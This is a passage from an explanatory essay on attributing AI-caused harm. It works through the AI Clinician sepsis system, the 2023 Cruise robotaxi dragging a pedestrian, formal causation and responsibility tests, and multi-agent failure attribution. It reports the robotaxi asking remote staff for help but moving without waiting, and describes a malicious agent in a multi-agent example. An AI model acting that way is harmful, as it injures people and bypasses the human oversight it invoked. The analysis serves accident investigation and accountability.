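The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they planned to include an improved version in a future release. Doctors had corrected little of the bias themselves. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar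 scores.

### The AI Clinician

The third system was designed to choose treatments, so its causal beliefs mattered directly. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a system for treating intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

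*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment on how the system's advice affects doctors, describes how the system was built. The developers used records of 17,083 patients from a teaching hospital in Boston, split them into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 patient states. For each state and each of 25 possible dose combinations, the system estimated how likely the patient was to move to each of the other states. These estimates are its causal model. Its goal was a separate scoring rule that gave 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. An algorithm then found the doses that maximized the expected score.

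The developers tested the system on records of 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals. They estimated an average score of 84.5 for the system's choices and 56.9 for the doctors' choices. If one ignores the discounting of later rewards, those scores correspond to roughly 8 and 22 deaths per 100 patients. The developers also found that patients whose doses were close to the system's recommendations died least often. The university's news article, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, says the system learned from about 100,000 patients, but most of those patients were in the test data.

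Hidden confounding could produce the second finding even if the choice of dose made no difference at all. Suppose the system and the doctors usually agree about stable patients, who need little, and often disagree about very ill ones:

| Patients | Dose matched | Deaths | Dose did not match | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (800) | 720 | 36 (5%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Very ill (200) | 60 | 24 (40%) | 140 | 56 (40%) |
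| All (1,000) | 780 | 60 (8%) | 220 | 60 (27%) |

Matching the system has no effect in either group, but the bottom row makes matching appear to have saved many lives. An analyst can correct for this only to the extent that the records show how ill each patient was. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that some fluid losses are missing from the electronic records the AI Clinician uses, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient whose doctor can see that she already has too much.

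The estimated score has a related weakness. To score a policy that nobody had followed, the developers gave most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the system would have. Few patients meet this condition over a long series of decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose 60% of the time in each of 18 four-hour blocks, only about one patient in 10,000 would match throughout. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) had already concluded that methods of this kind are unreliable for sepsis treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with simulated sepsis patients in which the true effects were known. A policy that looked good when scored from records did badly when the researchers ran it on the simulated patients.

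### Critics who blamed both the belief and the goal

The most detailed criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 500 models the developers had built, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. Sepsis patients are unlikely to do better untreated, so something was probably wrong with the model or the scoring.

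Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system from its published description, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence than the zero-drug result because it comes from one patient and a reconstruction that used different patients and one-hour blocks.

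Their explanation covers both columns of the table. They argue that the system avoided recommending the drugs because it had learned to associate them with death, since doctors give them to dying patients. That would be a false belief. They also object that the system's reward counted only long-term survival and ignored blood pressure, which would be a fault in the goal.

The objection to the goal seems weaker. Patients want to survive, and a normal blood pressure matters mainly because it helps them do so. Habli and colleagues note that doctors increasingly doubt whether one blood pressure target suits every sepsis patient. Rewarding short-term changes might well have helped the system learn what the drugs do, but it would then have corrected a false belief rather than a wrong goal.

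The following month, the developers published further details in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), where they maintained that the system had shown how to draw useful treatment recommendations from intensive-care data. But nobody could run the belief test, because nobody knew the right doses, and finding them would have required a trial.

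### What followed

Later systems mostly have the same problem. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients to study a narrower question, when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already on a first. According to Lesnick, who summarized the study for JournalFeed, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the model's recommendation. A narrower question makes it easier to list what might have influenced the doctors. But the data were retrospective, as ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) notes, so the result still depends on that list being complete. Lesnick found the study interesting but not a reason to change practice.

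A randomized trial can test the causal belief directly. MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients* lists one at the Cleveland Clinic. The trial began in April 2025 with a target of 300 patients, and its software prompts doctors to start vasopressin early for some patients and late for others, at random. The result would be relevant to any AI system that recommends early vasopressin, although the trial does not test an AI system's advice.

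Work from 2026 suggests the older criticisms still apply. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that systems trained on records cut into fixed blocks of time can adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular intervals. Testing them on records cut the same way doesn't reveal the fault and could lead researchers to start a trial too early. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, says such treatment policies still need prospective evaluation before hospitals use them.

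*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) presents a language-model system that writes its rationale only after selecting a treatment, so that the explanation cannot influence the choice. This protects patients from a persuasive but mistaken argument. It also means an inquiry could not use the rationale as evidence of why the system chose that treatment.

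The AI Clinician's lead developer has since questioned the goal too. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, argue that sepsis is the natural end of life for some frail or very ill patients, and that treating every death as a failure leads to aggressive care that prolongs suffering. If they are right, a system with perfect knowledge of the drugs' effects could still harm these patients by putting survival above everything else. The AI Clinician may therefore belong in the bottom right cell, though its critics' main reasons in 2019 were different.

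### When different beliefs and goals produce the same behaviour

The AI Clinician kept its causal model separate from its reward, so an investigator could change one and recalculate the doses. Many trained networks instead turn a patient's data directly into a score for each treatment. That score combines the treatment's expected effects with how much those effects matter.

Suppose a network decides whether to give a drug to frail patients. Let b be the increase in the chance of survival that it expects from the drug, w the weight it gives to a frail patient's survival, and c the burden of treatment. It gives the drug when

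b × w > c

The network gives the drug only when the burden c is below 0.02. It may have wrongly inferred from confounded records that the drug saves 2 frail patients in 100, while giving their survival full weight (0.02 × 1 = 0.02). Or it may have correctly inferred that the drug saves 10 in 100, while giving their survival one fifth of the usual weight (0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02). An investigator can't distinguish these two versions by varying the burden, because both change their decision at the same point. Announcing that the drug will fail half the time doesn't help either, because this halves both products.

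Other pairs of b and w would also produce the same decisions. Multiplying b by any positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves every decision unchanged, as long as b stays between 0 and 1. The logs can therefore determine only the product of b and w, not their separate values. The original two pairs would still lead to different verdicts, since one version of the network is mistaken about medicine and the other undervalues frail people.

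### Ways to separate them

An investigator could infer the network's causal belief by assuming that it gives every patient's survival the same weight. Then, if it treats fitter patients whenever the burden is below 0.10, its estimate of the drug's benefit must be five times as large for them as for frail patients. But whether the network weights patients equally is part of what the inquiry is trying to find out. Theorems about recovering a causal model from an agent's choices similarly assume that the investigator knows the agent's goal.

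Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work well either. The network might have no causal beliefs and simply have the goal of withholding the drug from frail patients. That explanation is about as simple as any that fits the logs, but few people would accept it without further evidence.

A better approach is to change the belief and leave the goal alone. The investigator describes a new drug and states that trials have shown it saves 10 in 100 frail patients. If the network gives full weight to their survival, it should now accept a burden of up to 0.10. If it gives their survival one fifth of that weight, it should still stop at 0.02. This works only if the system can take in the statement and act on it. A language model might be able to, but a network that reads only a fixed list of clinical measurements has no input for it.

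An investigator can retrain such a network twice, once on corrected records with the same reward and once on the original records with a corrected reward. This shows which of the developers' choices produced the behaviour, which is often what investigators need to know whom to question, but it doesn't find a belief or a goal inside the network. The retrained network is not the one that did the harm, and chance plays a part in training, so the investigator should compare several copies of each version. Correcting the records also requires knowing what was wrong with them.

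Even this division fails if the reward also comes from the records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained systems to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on each patient's disability after three months. In the version with the strongest result, the system seemed to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 points, a small advantage that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0002). The advantage had an E-value of about 18, so only a very strong hidden confounder could explain it away.

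The reward was confounded because disability after three months partly reflects how severe the stroke was to begin with, and patients with severe strokes received different treatment. Rhee used a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and rewarded the system only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). Rhee estimates that this correction would also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but the advantage fell by three quarters.

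Under the rerun test, the goal was at fault, because changing the reward removed the apparent improvement. Yet the people who chose the reward wanted patients to recover, which hardly anyone would call a wrong goal. They made a causal error by measuring recovery in a way that credited the system's choices with differences that existed before treatment. The failure therefore can't be clearly classified as a false belief or a wrong goal, but it is still possible to find out who chose the measure and whether they checked it.

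### If the inquiry cannot tell

An inquiry that can't tell whether a false belief or a wrong goal led to the harm should say so and set out the evidence for each. It will probably come under pressure to choose one for reasons other than the evidence. A developer may prefer a false belief because it sounds like an honest mistake, while an injured patient's family may prefer a wrong goal because it sounds like a decision to value her less.

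The inquiry can establish some facts without knowing which explanation is right. In the example of the frail patients, the network withheld a drug that would have saved 10 in 100 of them, even at burdens the hospital would have accepted. These facts may justify stopping the system from making such decisions alone. To repair the system, the developer should correct both the records and the reward, because fixing only the more likely fault could leave the behaviour unchanged, and then test the result on frail patients.

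If the inquiry can't tell whether the network had a false belief or a wrong goal, it should also find out why. If the developer discarded the training records or never wrote down how it calculated the reward, it partly caused the uncertainty, and a forum can ask about that directly. If the developer kept everything and the network still can't be separated into a belief and a goal, the developer couldn't have told them apart before release either. But it could still have compared the network's decisions for frail and fitter patients with what doctors would accept, and the inquiry should ask whether anyone did.

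## Establishing how far the system's action caused the harm

A system can act on a false belief, or for a wrong goal, and still do no harm. If the doctor would have withheld the drug anyway, the system's refusal changed nothing for the patient, even if its inference was bad. An inquiry therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Engineers and lawyers made that comparison in unusual detail after a robotaxi accident in San Francisco.

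### The Cruise accident

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk on 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Two cars were accelerating towards her, side by side, from across the junction. A person was driving the Nissan in the inner lane. The car in the outer lane was an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Most of the details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a second-by-second analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

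The woman crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath.

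About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again. The software had begun a manoeuvre to leave the traffic lane, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a loss of driving ability. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

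Exponent found no failed hardware and no malfunctioning software. It traced the second movement to three errors:

- *A wrong position.* Just before the impact, the car itself hid most of the woman from its laser sensors. They could see only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software had her in the wrong place.
- *A wrong type of collision.* From that position, the software concluded that she had hit the side of the car. After a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its instructions were to stop in the outermost lane.
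- *A wrong map.* The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore did not accept the car's position and moved it forward.

Exponent concludes that the root cause was the software's misidentification of the type of collision, and that the wrong position and the wrong map were contributing factors. The software had also repeatedly lost and regained its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference after the impact, because the software treats anything the car hits that isn't a vehicle as a person.

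The software had the wrong location for the woman, and so the wrong prediction of what do(pull over), in the notation used earlier, would do to her. It then followed a human decision, which Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, that the car could move by itself after a side impact. But the software, not a person, classified this collision as a side impact.

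### What the penalties were for

The dragging was also the part of the accident that Cruise failed to report. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it by the next morning, yet nobody mentioned it in that day's meetings with state and federal regulators. Staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging began. The shorter version left out the seconds in which the software, not the Nissan's driver, determined what happened to the woman, so anyone who knew only that version had good reason to blame the driver for everything.

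California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that state regulators called the cars a danger to public safety and that Cruise recalled all 950 of them to update the software. The technical failure therefore had consequences, but the fines were for failures of disclosure. Claims Journal (2024) reports that California's utilities commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, obtained $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

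These fines total about $2.1 million. Koopman writes that the injured woman's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise announced that its chief executive, two other senior executives and nine more people had left, and it cut 24% of its workforce. The police described the Nissan's driver as "most at fault" in their report, but had still not caught that driver when Koopman wrote in June 2024. Penalties like these are a poor guide to who caused the harm, because they depend on how candid each party was, how much money it had and whether it was caught.

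The company's own reports also call for some caution. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Smith objects in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. He also warns that the opposite simplification, "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", leaves out the driver who hit her first and fled.

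### Compared with what?

Under the *but-for test*, the usual first test of causation, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Quinn Emanuel applies this test to the Nissan when it writes that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver". Koopman calls a similar sentence in the same report narrowly true. But an outcome usually has many but-for causes, and the robotaxi would not have dragged the woman if it had not pulled over. Because the robotaxi both hit her and dragged her, each action needs its own comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

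The dragging is easy to attribute to the system. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged her, and Exponent says that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented it, because the car sent them a request for help but moved without waiting for an answer. How much the dragging added to her injuries remains uncertain. The DMV wrote only that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". A contractor found blood and skin along the car's path, which makes some further injury almost certain, but separating it from the effects of the two collisions would take medical evidence.

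Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her depends on which alternative action is considered. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped in time if its software had ordered full braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The actual order came about half a second later. Exponent still concludes that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Koopman considers an earlier alternative, in which the car drove more slowly and so had more time to respond. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires a driver to slow down or otherwise take care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

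Exponent's figures leave open whether a human driver could have avoided the collision. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a hazard they expect. A driver already watching a pedestrian stranded in the next lane might have reacted that quickly when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Reacting and braking would then have taken at most 2.8 seconds. So a perfect machine would have missed her, a very alert driver might have, and an average driver probably would not have. If an inquiry reports only that the collision was "unavoidable", readers can't tell which of these three was the standard.

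The car's recordings made it possible to work out, to within a few feet, what would have happened. Medical records rarely allow this for a single patient. In the drug example, 50 of 100 severe patients die without the drug and 30 die with it. If the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, it would have saved 20 of those 50, so the chance that withholding it caused any one of the 50 deaths is 40%. If the drug does kill some patients, the chance is higher, because the drug must save more than 20 others to bring the total down to 30.

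### When either of two causes would have been enough

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose a hospital sends every order for the drug to the scoring system and the pharmacy's safety software at once, and either program can stop it. Both block a patient's order. If either one had approved it, the other would still have blocked it, so by the but-for test neither program caused her to go without the drug. Beckers makes the same point with two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment.

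Lawyers have an alternative, the *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) test. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome but would not without it. The scoring system's refusal and the pharmacy's are each enough alone, so both pass.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead revise the counterfactual test. Under their definition, an investigator may hold some facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. If the outcome then changes, the suspected cause is a cause, provided that changing only part of it would not have changed the outcome. In the hospital, reversing both refusals gets the patient her drug but reversing only one does not, so the two refusals together are a cause and each is part of it.

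Holding facts fixed matters more when the checks run in sequence. Suppose the scoring system refuses the order first, so it never reaches the pharmacy's software, which would have blocked it. Under the but-for test, the scoring system is again not a cause, because the patient would have gone without the drug anyway. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the investigator holds fixed that the pharmacy's software blocked nothing, changes the refusal to an approval, and finds that the patient gets the drug. The scoring system therefore caused the outcome and the pharmacy's software did not. This is surely right, though the pharmacy's rule may still need fixing before it blocks someone else's order.

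NESS also handles this case if one follows the chain link by link, but it gives a strange result when the scoring system approves the drug and the pharmacy's software then blocks the order. The order reached the pharmacy because of the approval, so the approval counts as a cause of the patient not getting the drug. Beckers found this flaw in his assassins example and proposes a *counterfactual NESS* test, under which an act is a cause only if some alternative act would not have produced the same outcome through the same chain or part of it. Refusing would also have left the patient without the drug, through part of that chain, so the approval no longer counts as a cause.

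He prefers this test to Halpern and Pearl's because of how theirs handles the following case. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C, who would have held fire if B had shot, kills the prisoner. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts A's loading as part of a cause of the death, although B's gun was never fired. Few incidents will resemble this case. But backup checks are common in software, and an investigator who uses only the but-for test will clear every faulty check that had another faulty check behind it.

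### Degrees of responsibility

A cause can be more or less decisive. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of this, which Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, restate and build on:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the factor becomes decisive. A but-for cause is already decisive, so its k is 0 and its degree is 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. When both hospital programs refuse at once, one refusal must change before the other becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. If eleven models vote on the drug and all refuse, five votes must change before any one of the remaining votes becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is six to five, each vote in the majority has a degree of 1.

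To apply the measure to the robotaxi, one needs a small causal model of the pull-over. Exponent's findings suggest this one:

side-impact judgement = wrong position

dragging = side-impact judgement AND wrong map

| Error removed | What the car would have done | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | Registered a frontal collision and made an emergency stop | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong type of collision | Made an emergency stop | 0 | 1 |
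| Wrong map | Accepted its position in the outermost lane and stayed there | 0 | 1 |

The top row rests on the assumption that a correct position would have led to a correct judgement, which fits Exponent's description of how the software locates a collision. The bottom row is less certain because, although Exponent says the car already met the location requirement for an outermost-lane stop, Cruise redacted much of the detail about where the software would accept a stop. If another requirement would have moved the car anyway, correcting the map alone would have changed nothing. Engineers could check by running the car's recorded sensor data through the same software with the lane edge corrected.

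If the model is right, correcting any of the three errors would have prevented the dragging, so Exponent's distinction between a root cause and contributing factors is not a causal one. The distinction may still be a sensible guide to repairs. Koopman argues that maps will always contain errors and that the software has to tolerate them, which is a reason to work on the collision response first.

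The three degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of the blame. The Nissan's driver and the woman's decision to cross also each have a degree of 1 for the dragging. The measure cannot rank causes that were all needed, so it is informative mainly when causes duplicate one another. If a hospital has ten faulty checks, any one of which would have stopped the drug if it had worked, each has a degree of 1/10. Adding more bad software therefore makes each piece look less responsible, and an inquiry should not let a hospital or developer benefit from that.

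### What the agent could have expected

None of these tests considers what anyone could have foreseen. Beckers combines causation and foresight in one definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its act caused the outcome, by the counterfactual NESS test, and if the agent had an alternative that meets either of two conditions according to its own probabilities:

- The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
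- The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have been less likely to cause it.

The control condition he takes as met whenever the program is running correctly.

The condition about equal likelihood covers cases like a firing squad. Each of ten marksmen is certain that the others will shoot, so none thinks that holding fire would make the prisoner's death less likely. If only the likelihood of death counted, nobody would be responsible. But each marksman could have avoided being a cause of the death, and on Beckers's definition that is enough to make him responsible. Software agents that each rely on the others to go ahead are in much the same position.

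The likelihood of the outcome still matters more than the likelihood of being a cause of it. Beckers describes an assassin who can set off a bomb for certain by turning on a switch. If he leaves it off, he thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague's switch will set off the bomb. Because of the wiring, he has a 40% chance of being a cause of the explosion if he turns his switch on, and a 60% chance if he leaves it off. If he followed a rule only to avoid being a cause, he would turn it on, even though that makes the explosion certain.

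Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner measure *blameworthiness* in degrees. As Beckers presents it, the measure is how much the act raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, and it cannot fall below zero. The full version also makes an allowance for what the alternative would have cost, which the following example leaves out:

blame = P(injury | do(pull over)) − P(injury | do(stop))

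With invented figures for the robotaxi, where "injury" means further injury after the car first stopped:

| Probabilities taken from | Pull over | Stop | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own model, with nobody under the car | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The investigators' model, with a woman under the car | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Judged by its own false model, the system bears almost no blame. It would bear none if its model were slightly different and put the risk at 0.01 for pulling over and 0.02 for stopping in traffic, the sort of estimates that make a pull-over rule attractive. On Beckers's definition, the system would then not be responsible for the dragging, although it plainly caused it.

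### Whose model should count

It is often fair to assess a person's action using the probabilities they had at the time. A driver who had no way of knowing that someone was under the car is unlucky, and most people would not blame her much. But when a system acts on inferred causal relationships, the inquiry is also examining the system's probabilities. If those probabilities also set the standard, the systems with the worst models will be judged most leniently, and developers will have less reason to improve their models.

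The investigators' figures are unfair in the other direction because they include the fact that the woman was there. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose using the knowledge that the AI system ought to have had. When the robotaxi stopped, its software had registered a collision with something it was programmed to treat as a person. Its wheel had gone over something and triggered the anti-lock brakes, and a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view. Say that a competent system would have put the chance of someone being under the car at 30%:

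Pull over: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284

Stop: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037

Blame is then about 0.25. If there were only a 5% chance that someone was there, blame would be about 0.05, still five times the figure from the system's own model. Staying put can be the better choice even if the system isn't sure that it has trapped somebody.

People have to choose the 30%, and they will disagree about it after an accident. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to follow a pedestrian through such a collision, and described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for one car to knock a pedestrian into another's path. He seems right on the point that matters here, because the software did not need to predict the Nissan's collision to allow for the possibility that a person it had just hit and lost track of was still there.

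Expected knowledge looks like the best standard for judging a design, but the other two figures are also worth reporting. The system's own figure of 0.01 helps to explain why it acted. The gap between 0.01 and 0.25 measures how far its model fell short of what it should have been, which the people who built and approved the system need to explain. Their own blame needs a separate calculation, based on their acts and knowledge, because they were choosing a rule for every collision rather than for this one alone.

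Schölkopf and Jin go further when a system can ask a person for help. They hold both the AI system and whoever designed its mechanism for asking responsible if a person deciding alone would have avoided the harm. The robotaxi asked for help but did not wait, so its designers would have to explain why the request did not keep the car still. Less convincingly, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility in the same way when the system failed to ask and a person would have made the same mistake. Asking would not have prevented the harm in that case, so it would be clearer to call the failure to ask a breach of duty that caused no harm.

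### Failures in a chain of agents

Many systems now divide a task among several AI agents that exchange instructions and results. When the task fails, an investigator first has to find the action that caused the failure. *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark of 184 records of failed tasks, tests whether automated methods can do this. According to Du and Chen, the best methods, which use a language model to analyze the log, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

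Part of the problem is that the methods have to attribute each failure to a single agent. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the *Who&When* records, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the benchmark's label attributed the failure to a different agent. Such a failure usually has at least two causes.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, show how to divide responsibility among agents when the outcome also depends on chance. For example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time and car 2 60% of the time. They crash only if neither stops, so the risk would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had braked. Their choices raised the risk to 1, and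 responsibility for that increase of 0.88 is divided between them.

Mu and Najib divide it by the *Shapley value*, the averaging method behind the SHAP scores described earlier. They start with both cars braking, change one car's choice at a time, and average over the two possible orders:

| | If this car's choice changes first | If it changes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.12 → 0.60, a rise of 0.48 | 0.20 → 1, a rise of 0.80 | 0.64 |
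| Car 2 | 0.12 → 0.20, a rise of 0.08 | 0.60 → 1, a rise of 0.40 | 0.24 |

These figures are shares of a total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees. The cars behaved identically, but car 1 bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. That makes sense if responsibility should depend on the ability to prevent harm. It would be hard to accept if car 2's owner had let its brakes wear out, since the neglect would reduce car 2's share. Schölkopf and Jin make a related objection that using Shapley values tends to place blame on whichever agent contributes most to the task.

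### Rerunning the event

Du and Chen's system, Audita, tests causal claims by rerunning the event. Agents sign every message they exchange and cite the messages that prompted it, and a sealed record makes later changes detectable. After a failure, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, like the pharmacy rule that never had an order to block. It grades the rest by the Halpern–Pearl definition and the 1/(k + 1) formula. It then reruns the event with each supposed cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls. Separately, it checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance.

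Du and Chen tested methods of assigning responsibility on language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and reran the failures. Between 95% and 98% of the failures had joint causes, typically a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that would have prevented the wrong result if it had done its job. Each method's error was the distance between its answers and the true degrees of responsibility. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.589, the Shapley method 0.223, and Audita 0.159 without access to the correct answers.

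These scores favor Audita somewhat, because Du and Chen computed the "true" degrees from the same theory of causation and duty that Audita uses. A method based on another reasonable idea of responsibility would lose points wherever it disagreed with that theory. The Shapley method also beat Audita when the agents ran on the smallest model tested. The results on 300 simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault are more persuasive, because blaming someone for such an accident is a mistake on any theory. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, and Audita never named one. The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by now, so current ones may do better.

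A rerun is exact only if investigators can reproduce every component, including the model's weights and random seeds. Processing several requests together can also change the arithmetic slightly. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, like the one behind the PocketOS deletion, investigators would have to repeat the run many times and report how often the outcome changed. They would also miss any influence outside the recorded messages, such as one agent altering a file that another agent later read.

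A successful rerun can still identify an innocent agent as a cause of the harm. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that follows the rule "if the victim's message is present, send the harmful command and cite that message". Removing the victim's message prevents the harm, so the victim is a genuine but-for cause with a degree of 1, and a rerun done honestly confirms this. Audita does not find the victim culpable because it also requires a breach of duty. Its verdict therefore depends heavily on which duties people registered. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

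## Deciding which people are responsible

Once an inquiry has shown that a system's action caused the harm, it has to decide who should answer for it. The system can't answer for the harm, so the inquiry has to consider the people who built, deployed and supervised it. Some philosophers think that sometimes none of these people will deserve blame, even for a harm that seems to call for it, which would be a responsibility gap. The worry is greatest when a system acts on a causal relationship it has inferred, because nobody chose the belief that led to the harm.

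### The argument for a gap

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it behaves as its manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator had too little control to deserve blame, and people look to the manufacturer instead. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with learning machines neither of them is responsible. With a fourth step to complete it, the argument is:

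1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict its behaviour and had control over it.
2. A learning machine follows rules that its manufacturer and operator did not write and in principle cannot predict.
3. So neither of them is responsible when such a rule leads to harm.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible, although it seems right that somebody should be.

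Robert Sparrow made a parallel argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and concluded that nobody could fairly blame any of them for an atrocity the weapon committed. Because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it, he argued that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face the responsibility gap.

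The argument applies well to inferred causes. Suppose a hospital's system relies on 5,000 inferred causal relationships, each with a 99.9% chance of being harmless. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 5,000 are harmless is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%. The developer can be almost certain that at least one is harmful, yet have no reason to suspect any particular one. If step 1 requires the developer to foresee the specific inference that led to the patient's death, no developer will meet that requirement.

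The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes a more moderate version of the argument to Matthias: the less people can control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less anyone can reasonably hold them responsible. On this reading, developers are less to blame the more the system learns for itself, but they may still be partly to blame.

Blame is only part of what can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*, separate four problems, which might arise in the hospital as follows:

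- A *culpability gap*: nobody deserves blame for the patient's death. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- A *moral accountability gap*: the doctor cannot explain to the patient's family why she went without the drug, because the doctor does not know.
- A *public accountability gap*: a public hospital cannot explain the decision to the regulator or to parliament.
- An *active responsibility gap*: before anyone comes to harm, the data scientists assume that patient safety is the doctors' job and the doctors assume that it is the data scientists', so nobody looks for false beliefs.

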